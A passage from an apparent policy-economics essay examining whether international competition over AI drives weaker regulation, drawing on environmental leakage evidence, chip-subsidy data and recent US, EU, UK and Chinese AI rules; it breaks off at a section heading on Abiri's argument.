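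Competition need not lower standards. Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, modelled communities that use taxes and environmental standards to attract capital and so raise wages. If the residents of each community are alike, majority voting leads to a zero tax on capital and an efficient standard. Because investors can earn the same return elsewhere, a stricter standard ultimately lowers local wages rather than investors' returns. Residents therefore both pay for cleaner air and benefit from it, so they choose the standard at which a slight improvement would be worth just what it would cost them in wages.

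*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) lists the conditions behind results of this kind. Communities must be too small to affect the wider capital market, must not act strategically towards their neighbours, and must have enough kinds of tax to charge residents and firms for the services each receives. If a government can tax only capital, it loses revenue whenever a firm leaves, so it sets standards that are too lax.

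Competition over advanced AI meets few of these conditions. The United States and China are large and watch each other closely, and a handful of firms dominate the market. The harm may also cross borders. Oates distinguishes pollution whose effects depend on the world total, such as carbon dioxide, from pollution that affects only the place that emits it, such as contamination of local drinking water. The risk of losing control of a powerful AI system resembles carbon dioxide pollution. Errors in a school's marking software are more like local water contamination, and governments competing for firms could still regulate such uses sensibly.

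American environmental regulation does not show a clear race to the bottom, even where theory allows one. Oates reports that 82 local air pollution programmes existed by 1956, before strict federal standards arrived in 1970, and that smoke had already declined in several large cities. The Reagan administration later handed some environmental responsibilities back to the states, and studies of the period found no general decline in environmental quality. Another study, covering 1977 to 1994, found that states spent more on reducing pollution when their neighbours were strict but did not spend less when their neighbours were lax.

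Oates concludes that intense competition for investment does not by itself prove that standards are too low. That is fair, but federal minimum standards limited how far American states could lower their own throughout the later period, and countries competing over AI have no such minimum standards.

### When a strict market sets the standard

A large market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere. In 1967 California introduced vehicle emissions standards that later became the basis for federal ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the international version the Brussels effect. Foreign firms adopt the European Union's rules so they can sell there, then find it easier to follow those rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

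A firm can sell one version that follows the strict rules everywhere, make a separate version for the strict market, or leave that market. Suppose it sells 100 units in the strict market and 300 elsewhere, and complying with the strict rules costs 1 per unit. A single version costs 400 in compliance. Two versions cost 100 plus the expense of maintaining a second product, so the firm will choose a single version if that expense is more than 300. It will leave the strict market if its profit there, before these costs, is less than the cost of the cheaper option.

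For AI, this suggests rules about how a developer trains a model are more likely to spread than rules about how it presents the model to users. Training a second version of a leading model is very expensive, but adding a warning or blocking a feature in one country is cheap. In 2022, before the EU's AI Act was final, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued that parts of it would probably have a Brussels effect, particularly on large American firms selling systems the Act classes as high-risk.

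Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold are more doubtful, and consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They accept that the effect exists, citing Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. But they note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe and gave legal uncertainty as the reason. A delayed launch is weaker evidence against the effect than leaving the market, since a firm that launches late may still have changed its product to comply.

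The effect also depends on firms expecting a rule to last. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) argues that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility as a source of global norms. A firm has little reason to rebuild its products around a standard it expects the EU to relax. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) considers a milder form of influence, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from one another. That would not force any firm to comply, but it could make it easier for other governments to write their own rules.

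### How states and firms use the rules

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Finally, a company can withdraw from the market. Companies look ahead, so they are more likely to comply if they expect the government to step up enforcement.

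*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines how firms might respond to the EU's AI Act through "avoision", conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking it. A government that wants to stop this has to rewrite its rules or extend their reach, and either may bring it into conflict with other governments. Lancieri and his co-authors describe this as a choice between regulatory arbitrage, in which firms exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, in which each country enforces its rules so firmly that firms must build separate products or leave.

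Governments also use strict rules to compete. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) shows how data and privacy laws can disadvantage foreign developers, whether or not governments intend it. By 2024 the EU had judged data protection in only fifteen places good enough for personal data to flow there freely. China requires security assessments for some data transfers abroad, and foreign firms have complained that they do not know which data count as "important". Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said that European companies would have priority in using European data.

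Copyright law can help or hinder AI developers. A country that lets them train on protected works without permission lowers their costs, like a subsidy paid for by its authors instead of its taxpayers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Faivre and Cen discuss, an American court moved in this direction by holding that using copyrighted books for training was fair use. A stricter country cannot stop such training abroad, but it can try to control whether developers sell the resulting models at home.

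Lancieri and colleagues also stress capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. They say that technology companies blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law by capturing Ireland's privacy regulator, and that the French AI company Mistral partly succeeded in bending EU rules to its interests. Firms in the export illustration have a reason to seek such influence, since each earns a profit of 21.16 in the subsidy war, 16 with no policy and 6.25 under the joint levy. A firm that persuades its government to cite foreign competition can be 14.91 better off than under the joint levy, while its country is 8.82 worse off.

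Regulatory capture makes it harder to tell why a government deregulates. The government may be playing a best response to its rivals, or it may have adopted its own industry's interests. An international agreement could remove the pressure from rivals, but a captured government would not want to sign one.

### How much activity moves when countries tighten their rules

Environmental regulation provides the longest record of how firms respond when some countries have stricter rules than others. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed studies of manufacturing and found that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with other influences on industry.

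One study in their review, covering trade among 42 countries in 62 sectors, found that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10 per cent, imports rose by 0.2 per cent on average. These gaps explained just 0.01 per cent of the variation in trade. The effect is small partly because complying with environmental rules costs companies little. In 2005 American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4 per cent of their turnover on it, and even steelmakers and oil refiners spent only about 1 per cent.

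Firms respond more to regulation when moving is easy. Dechezleprêtre and Sato review a study of 1982 data which found that differences in environmental regulation between American states had no systematic effect on where firms built new plants. But within New York State, strictly regulated counties attracted nearly 63 per cent fewer relocating plants than other counties. American multinationals in strictly regulated counties also increased their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. Other studies found no such movement abroad, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato consider the evidence on foreign investment unsettled.

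More recent work estimates leakage directly. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) studied 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 per cent, but the average was 14 per cent because some rates were much higher, particularly in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. For cement and steel, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* roughly estimates that leakage through trade offset 13 per cent of the cut in domestic emissions.

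These rates are far below the two thirds in the export illustration, where the firms sell identical products and face no obstacles to expanding. Models also tend to predict more leakage than researchers later observe. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found that models predicted average leakage of 27 per cent, with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent. When they pooled studies of actual trade in goods, they found no statistically significant effect. They did find that firms shifted investment towards places without carbon trading.

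The low figures for trade may understate how much industry strict rules would drive abroad, because governments softened the rules where they most feared leakage. The EU gave vulnerable industries many of their emission permits for free. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, industrial emissions fell by less than 9 per cent between 2013 and 2022, while those of the more strictly regulated energy sector fell by nearly 30 per cent. Little industry moved, partly because it faced weak rules. The scheme still cut carbon emissions by 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, with economic effects that were either insignificant or positive, according to research summarised in the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*.

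Relocation is easier for AI developers than for steelmakers in one respect, because they can train a model in one country and serve customers in another without paying for shipping. But data centres are expensive, need large supplies of electricity and cannot move once built, and studies of trade find weaker effects in capital-intensive industries. The evidence on investment is probably the best guide, because an industry that is building most of its capacity now can respond to a strict rule by putting the next data centre elsewhere, without closing any existing ones.

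The amount of danger that moves abroad also matters more than the amount of activity that does. If displaced work is d times as dangerous abroad as it was at home, and the leakage rate is ℓ, driving work out of the country reduces the total danger only when ℓ × d is less than 1. At 14 per cent leakage, foreign work would have to be about seven times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. At two thirds, one and a half times would be enough. This calculation doesn't count the added safety that a good rule brings to the work that stays at home.

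Leakage falls when more countries act. In the model-based studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowered the estimated leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. One of those studies predicted that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the EU's efforts. The advanced AI industry is even more concentrated than emissions are, so adding one country could make more difference than adding dozens of others.

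### Rules on training and rules on sale

A developer can avoid a country's rules on AI models trained there by moving its training abroad, but it can avoid rules on models sold there only by giving up customers.

| | Rule applies where the model is trained | Rule applies where the model is sold |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Training licences, limits on computing power, data-centre taxes | Tests before sale, bans on particular uses, liability to customers |
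| **Who must comply** | Developers working in the country | Domestic and foreign sellers alike |
| **How to avoid it** | Train elsewhere | Leave the market or change the local version |
| **Effect on exports** | Domestic developers bear a cost their rivals may not | None, if developers can sell a different version abroad |
| **Dangers it can miss** | Models trained abroad | Accidents, theft and internal use before any sale |

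In the export illustration, if firm 1's own government imposes a rule that adds 3 to the firm's costs and there are no other policies, the firm's sales fall from 4 units to 2 and its rival's rise from 4 to 5. If the buyers' country instead imposes the rule on everything sold there, each firm sells 3 units. World output falls by 2 units instead of 1, but neither firm gains on the other. The claim that strict countries fall behind is therefore much stronger for rules on training than for rules on sale.

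Sellers can still object that a particular rule treats them unequally. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that the EU's Digital Markets Act and similar rules elsewhere single out large American firms, which spend money and engineers' time on compliance while their Chinese rivals do not. If that is right, the remedy is to apply the same obligations to Chinese sellers, not to stop regulating sales.

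A government can partly turn a production rule into a sales rule. The EU's carbon border charge makes importers of certain goods pay the same carbon price as European producers, so that both compete on equal terms inside Europe. Umweltbundesamt's *Export Carbon Leakage* (2026) points out that the charge does nothing for European producers selling in countries with lower carbon prices. An AI equivalent would let developers sell a model only if they had trained it under approved safeguards, wherever they trained it. It would likewise do nothing for domestic developers selling in countries with weaker rules, and it would not apply to a developer that kept its most powerful model for its own use or supplied it only to a foreign army.

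## Checking the model against what governments spend on AI

A country that adopts a strict rule loses more business to foreign firms if their governments subsidise them. The subsidy model implies that they will, because any government with a large firm in a market with few sellers gains by subsidising that firm, whatever its rivals do. If the model is right, support should exist in every rival country and go mainly to industries with few sellers. It should also continue after rivals' spending has cancelled out the benefit.

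Versions of the model in which subsidies are strategic complements also imply that governments copy each other. The export illustration does not.

### What governments have announced and what they have paid

Most of the largest public programmes connected with AI pay for chips. The headline amounts, which Hashimzade and Sun list, measure different things.

| Programme | Headline figure | What it counts |
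|---|---|---|
| **US CHIPS and Science Act** | $52.7 billion | Public money for factories and research |
| **European Chips Act** | €43 billion | A target for public and private investment together |
| **China's chip fund, third phase** | ¥344 billion (about $47.5 billion) | Capital of a state investment fund |
| **Semicon India** | ₹760 billion (about $10 billion) | Public money |

The American programme has the clearest accounts. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in *Semiconductors* (2026) that the Department of Commerce had awarded companies about $31 billion by April 2026 but paid out only $13.1 billion. Intel received $7.9 billion, or 60 per cent of the payments, after the department dropped the project milestones the company had not yet met and took 9.9 per cent of its shares. The department also had $11 billion for research, but it cancelled awards worth $7.8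 billion and has spent about $0.5 billion.

Only roughly 40 per cent of the awards went to projects making the leading-edge logic chips used in AI and high-performance computing, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. That is about $12 billion, and some of those chips will go into products other than AI systems. The headline figure also leaves out tax relief. The website Legis1 mentions a 35 per cent investment tax credit, which would be worth $3.5 billion to a firm that spent $10 billion on a qualifying plant.

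The amount European taxpayers have paid is harder to establish. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the European Commission approved state aid for 11 projects worth more than €32 billion in public and private money. AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) credits the Act with helping to mobilise more than €52 billion in public and private money. Some announced projects never happen. *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) recounts that Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg in July 2025, although the German government had pledged nearly €10 billion towards it. Paulic reported for Agence Europe that the Commission has since proposed a second Chips Act and hopes to mobilise €120 billion by 2035.

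China's fund had two earlier phases, in 2014 and 2019, which bring its total capital to about ¥687 billion, or $98 billion. This figure overstates the subsidy because an investment fund may get its money back, but it also excludes cheap state credit and preferences in government purchasing. The United States has also begun to combine subsidy with investment. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares valued at $277 million in exchange for $277 million in funding. If that valuation is right, the funding was an investment rather than a gift.

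Direct support for AI developers is much smaller. Beijing commits ¥100 million a year (about $14 million) to computing subsidies, and Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Shenzhen offers ¥500 million a year (about $70 million) and covers up to half of a firm's computing costs. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $100 million or more. City schemes of this size can help firms adapt existing models, but they cannot fund the development of frontier models.

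Government support has therefore spread among the rivals, as the model implies. But almost any theory of industrial policy would imply the same, so the timing and targets of the subsidies are a better test of the model.

### Whether subsidies follow one another

Global Trade Alert, which has recorded government measures affecting trade since 2009, provides most of the evidence on timing. Using its records for 2021 to 2023, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) found in *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* that one large economy subsidised a product within a year of another's subsidy for the same product in an average of 73.8 per cent of cases.

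| First to subsidise | China follows | EU follows | United States follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | – | 93% | 82% |
| **EU** | 66% | – | 72% |
| **United States** | 55% | 74% | – |

A government that often subsidises a product will soon "follow" its rivals by coincidence, so these rates don't necessarily show retaliation. If it introduced subsidies for each product at random times, averaging 1.34 a year, the chance of at least one within 12 months would be 1 − e^(−1.34), or 74 per cent.

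Coincidence could also explain why following has become more common. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) found that between one-third and two-thirds of subsidies followed a rival's within a year in 2009–16, and often more than 60 to 80 per cent did after 2020. But the annual number of selective measures in the data also rose, from about 1,100 before 2020 to almost 1,900. If subsidies grew in proportion and their timing was random, that increase alone would raise a following rate of 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

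Evenett and colleagues also ran an exploratory regression on measures from 2023. Governments intervened more in products that other governments had targeted the year before, even after allowing for differences between countries and broad industries, and for each country's existing export strength in the product. This is better evidence of tit for tat, but the regression could not control for conditions specific to each product, so a worldwide shortage of one type of chip could produce the same pattern.

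Individual cases show more about motives. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits for clean technology manufactured in America. Martín Espejo writes that European governments feared it would draw investment across the Atlantic. The EU responded with subsidies and industrial laws of its own. Europe and the United States also spent heavily on their aircraft manufacturers for decades. They agreed to scale back only after the World Trade Organization authorised trade retaliation worth $7.5 billion a year in one case and $4 billion in the other.

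Governments can also respond to a subsidy with a trade barrier. In the 2021–23 data, the United States introduced an import restriction within a year of a Chinese subsidy for the same product 73 per cent of the time, though the timing may again be coincidental. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* describes research finding that foreign tariffs offset part of the growth Chinese firms gained from subsidies. A government that expects this has less reason to subsidise exports.

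### Which firms and industries get the money

Subsidies have shifted towards advanced technology. Martín Espejo calculated the share of subsidy measures that covered at least one advanced technology product or "dual-use" item (one with both civilian and military uses).

| | 2009–16 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | 85% | 98% |
| **EU** | 50% | 70% |
| **United States** | 33% | 76% |

The American share had already risen to 57 per cent in 2017–19, when the United States was imposing tariffs on China and restricting sales to Huawei. The EU's share stayed at or below 50 per cent until 2022.

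These percentages are based on the number of measures, so a grant of $1 million counts as much as one of $1 billion, and a broad scheme counts as strategic if a single product on its list does. *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors* (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, 2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates the subsidy amounts for 2015 to 2023. By its estimates, China's subsidies were higher in strategic industries relative to value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the inputs it buys. In the United States and the EU, however, subsidies were higher in other industries, and agriculture was among those with the largest increases. The estimates are rough because they are derived from counts of measures and leave out state loans and tax breaks, including the American tax credit for chip plants.

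An industry can also be strategic when it has many sellers. Hundreds of firms compete in China's clean-energy industries, and Martín Espejo attributes the industries' falling costs more to rapid growth, local suppliers and this competition than to subsidies. Supporting so many exporters would make little sense as a way to capture foreign profits, because they would compete those profits away. Advanced chips fit the theory better, since only a few companies can make them.

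The ownership of the subsidised firms is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the export illustration, a government loses its reason to subsidise a firm once foreigners own more than a quarter of it. Yet Germany pledged nearly €10 billion to Intel, an American company, and the United States awarded $225 million to Bosch, a German one, for a plant in California. American law lets companies based abroad apply for subsidies if they spend the money on facilities in the United States. Both governments evidently wanted the factories on their own territory, even if much of the profit went abroad.

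### What the subsidies have achieved

Governments introduced 2.5 times as many new industrial policy measures in 2025 as the pre-pandemic average, according to *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, an article by IMF staff (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026). Governments have used such measures even when their budgets were tight. Evenett and colleagues found that, after accounting for other differences between countries, governments with worse credit ratings used more of these measures in 2023 than other governments did.

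Europe's chip industry shows how rivals' spending can cancel out a subsidy. Annual investment is about five times higher than before the Chips Act, and one projection is that the EU's manufacturing capacity will grow by 38 per cent by 2030. But Lotito notes that capacity elsewhere should grow about as fast, which would leave the EU's share at around 8 per cent. The EU's target for the most advanced chips was 20 per cent. Science|Business reported that Pierre Chastanet of the European Commission blamed a huge increase in investment by other countries and said the first Act had at least maintained Europe's share.

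Without the Act, that share might have fallen, so each government may be right that it cannot stop alone. The Commission proposed a larger programme, although a government that regretted the contest might be expected to seek a truce. The proposal is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but equally with a government that wants the factories for their own sake.

Rotunno and colleagues simulated the worldwide effects of the subsidy changes from 2015 to 2023. When only China changed its subsidies, its exports from strategic industries rose by about 12 per cent in the long run, while those of the EU and the United States fell by around 2 per cent. When the EU or the United States acted alone, its strategic exports rose by only about 2 per cent. When all countries changed their subsidies, real wages rose in most countries because the subsidies favoured industries that become more productive as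 they grow. But the cost to taxpayers exceeded this gain, so real income fell in most countries and worldwide. Adding American and Chinese tariffs up to March 2026 brought the worldwide loss to 0.3 per cent.

The simulation supports the claim that governments can all lose by subsidising, but for a different reason, because it assumes perfect competition and so leaves no foreign profits to capture. It also doesn't test whether the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If a country would have had a higher income after ending its subsidies alone, its government either made a mistake or wanted something other than income.

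Evidence from individual firms also suggests modest returns. Jakubik and colleagues report that subsidies are associated with lasting increases in investment, but the effects on output and productivity fade quickly and can reverse after a few years. Support works better for inputs than for finished products, which is one reason to support chips.

### Other reasons for the same spending

One way to separate rivalry from other motives is to ask what a government would do if its rivals stopped subsidising. A government that only wanted to take or defend market share would then have less to gain from a research subsidy, and it should welcome an agreement to stop. A government worried about its chip supply might keep subsidising anyway.

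Security of supply mattered in Europe. The first Chips Act followed pandemic shortages that held up production of cars and medical equipment. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the proposal to replace it, also begins with supply shortages and the chips that AI data centres need. A country that wants an alternative to a single foreign supplier may benefit from new factories in a friendly country, so the subsidies need not be a contest. They become one when governments also want their rival to have less. After 2020, more than a third of the American measures with a stated motive cited national security or geopolitics, which could mean either securing supply or holding back a rival.

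Governments' stated motives are only a partial guide to their real ones, because officials have reasons to choose respectable ones. For trade-distorting measures from 2023 that came with an official motive, governments cited competitiveness in 37 per cent of cases, climate change in 28 per cent, security or geopolitics in 20 per cent, supply-chain resilience in 15 per cent and protectionism in none.

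Market failures are another justification. The Commission argued in 2022 that European chip firms lacked risk capital and skilled staff, and that factories were too expensive and slow to build without public support. Jakubik and colleagues found that industrial policy can be up to four times as effective in industries with large market distortions, such as a heavy dependence on outside finance. But Lotito points out that the Commission's own evaluation did not compare the start-ups the Commission funded with similar applicants it rejected. The evaluation therefore cannot show that the money solved a problem private investors would have left unsolved.

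Domestic politics also affects the spending. Evenett and colleagues found more measures in countries with an election in the same year or the next. Governments also favoured industries in which their country was already a strong exporter. This may reflect lobbying by established firms, but it also fits the subsidy model, in which governments should back the strongest firms. The industry does ask for support. In July 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, urged EU governments to set aside at least €20 billion for chips.

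These explanations can all be partly true, and they probably are for chip spending. The more of the spending they explain, the less a truce between rivals would reduce it.

### When most of the investment is private

Companies pay for most of the work on the most advanced AI systems. Qian and colleagues cite a report that Google alone had committed more than $100 billion to developing AI. That sum is about three times what the Department of Commerce has awarded to all the companies in its chip programme, and more than seven times what the department had paid them by April 2026.

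Measured subsidies are also far smaller than the simplest version of the model implies. In the equilibrium of the export illustration, each government pays its firm 11.52, half of the firm's profit of 23.04. If profit made up only a fifth of value added, the subsidy would be 10 per cent of value added. Rotunno and colleagues put direct subsidies to goods industries at 1.8 per cent of value added in China, 1.3 per cent in the United States and 0.6 per cent in the EU. They also cite an estimate of about 5 per cent for Chinese semiconductor firms. Part of the gap comes from the tax breaks and loans they left out. The 11.52 also does not include the economic cost of raising taxes, which could explain more of the gap.

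In the model, a subsidy matters only if it changes what the firm does. A grant for a data centre that a company would have built anyway goes to its shareholders and gives foreign rivals no reason to scale back. A 35 per cent tax credit could well determine where a chip company builds its next plant, and a computing subsidy could determine whether a small Chinese firm trains a model at all. But neither explains why the largest developers spend so much, since they would have strong commercial reasons to keep racing even without government support.

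Chip subsidies can still affect that private race. If they increase the world's capacity to make chips, they lower the price of computing power for developers in every country that can buy the chips. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power for everyone makes a disaster more likely when more capable systems are much harder to make safe. Chip subsidies could therefore make AI development more dangerous even if governments give AI developers no money.

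Budgets also leave out help that costs a government little, so a government can support its AI industry heavily while spending almost nothing on it. A company with $100 billion to invest may care less about a grant than about a quick connection to the electricity grid, a building permit or an exemption from a safety test.

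## Checking the model against how governments have regulated AI

Because governments can grant exemptions from rules at so little expense, a race between countries should affect their laws at least as much as their spending. If racing explains weak regulation, governments should delay or weaken their rules when rivals gain ground, and cite competition as the reason. They should also be most reluctant to adopt rules that slow the training of advanced models, and have much less reason to drop rules on how domestic banks or employers use AI.

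### Federal policy in the United States

American federal policy fits these predictions best. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it, the United States would lose the AI arms race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

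The ban never became law. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, after members of both parties and Republican governors objected to it over child safety and states' rights. Almost every senator therefore voted against the proposal that best fits the race explanation. Republicans began promoting similar language again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but Congress did not pass it.

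Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. An executive order cannot void a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade states to back down.

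The order that Trump postponed in May 2026 to avoid endangering the American lead is a more ambiguous case. He signed a version of it in early June. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats this as a sharp change of policy. According to 王 (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, published on a Chinese military news site, the scheme is voluntary and involves no licence, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had pressed for 14. 王 also writes that models such as Anthropic's Mythos had shown they could find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

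So an administration that puts the lead first still introduced a review, but a weaker one than it had planned. It cut 60 days from the review, between a fifth and a third of the six-to-nine-month lead that David Sacks claimed that same month. But even a 90-day review need not have slowed research by 90 days, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the last one.

In September a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. According to Superville and Tang, he also accepted that some regulation was necessary, but he gave no specifics and said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Only part of this answer concerns the race. A president who thinks the harms won't happen would see little reason to regulate even if China had no AI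 industry.

The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the same day that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive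 order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Members of Congress have proposed dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The most ambitious was a 269-page draft from June 2026 by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

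Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The bill's likely terms have therefore become stricter in a year when, by most accounts, Chinese developers continued to advance. The race explanation does not predict this, though Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November.

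### Binding rules in American states

Despite federal efforts to stop them, states have adopted binding rules for the companies that lead the race. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws for the largest developers. Massachusetts legislators are negotiating a bill that could require independent evaluations of models.

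These rules show that a country can impose some binding safety requirements on its leading developers in the middle of a race. A defender of the race explanation could fairly reply that the rules place little burden on developers. Publishing a framework does not delay training, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for Anthropic, which has told investors it could be worth more than $2 trillion.

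Another reply is that a U.S. state is not a player in the race between countries. Californians receive only part of what the nation gains by leading, so their legislature has less reason than the federal government to protect the lead. That could explain why the state and federal governments disagree while facing the same Chinese competition. It does not explain the Senate vote, since senators are also responsible for national security.

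Colorado's experience looks at first like better evidence for the race. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on "high-risk" AI, which would have made companies assess and manage the risk of discrimination. After heavy criticism from industry, legislators delayed the law and then replaced it in May 2026. Under the new law, companies must tell people when AI materially influences a decision about something like a job or a loan, and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. EPIC, a privacy group, says the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

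But neither Colorado's law nor the legal argument against it fits the race model. Colorado was regulating decisions about jobs, loans and insurance, not the training of advanced models. When xAI sued in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, the department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race, sex and religion, violating the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The case shows that a federal campaign justified by competition with China also reaches laws that have little to do with that competition. The legal argument does not reveal the administration's full motive, because lawyers choose arguments that can win.

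### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU adopted the world's most extensive AI law during the race, then moved to delay part of it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

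The Commission's reasons were that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and that simpler rules would make European firms more competitive. It had already raised the second concern in April 2025, when it asked how it could reduce the Act's burden, especially for smaller firms, and declared its aim of making Europe a global leader in AI.

The European Commission's choice of which rules to postpone is more informative. It proposed to delay the rules on high-risk uses but keep the duties on developers of the most capable models. A government afraid of slowing its own race for advanced AI would have done the reverse. Europe has few such developers, so those duties fall largely on American companies, while the high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers and start-ups. The proposal therefore looks more like an attempt to relieve European firms than an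 attempt to reach superintelligence first.

In the United Kingdom, ministers delayed a planned AI bill in 2025, saying they would prepare a more comprehensive one. Abiri attributes the delay to concern that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. British founders had encouraged that concern, with 43 per cent saying in a survey by Tech Nation, which represents technology firms, that they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The survey does not show how many would go, or whether AI rules would be the cause. The pressure here is competition for companies, as regulatory competition theory describes, and a British government could feel it without any hope of overtaking the United States or China.

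### Binding rules in China

China has promoted AI and regulated it at the same time. Its generative AI measures of July 2023 require providers to file their algorithms with the state, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The government softened the draft before adopting it, dropping a general licence requirement and a demand for accuracy that no developer could have met, and said it wanted to support the technology. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Both the softening and the reason given for it fit the race explanation.

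The remaining rules were still strict enough to delay releases. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Abiri cites, calls the measures "quite heavy-handed" and reports that analysts in China feared they would slow domestic firms more than Western ones. The process later became routine. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

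China could adopt these rules despite the race partly because they apply to services offered to the public. A developer can train a more capable model, or use it internally, without waiting for approval. The Communist Party also values control over what citizens read enough to accept some delay, so the measures are a poor guide to how strictly China would regulate a danger that did not threaten the Party. But they do show that a country in the race can adopt binding rules.

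American officials have not always taken China's AI measures into account. In January 2025 Sacks complained that the Biden administration had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." Those measures had by then been in force for more than a year.

### Abiri's argument that deregulation does not pay

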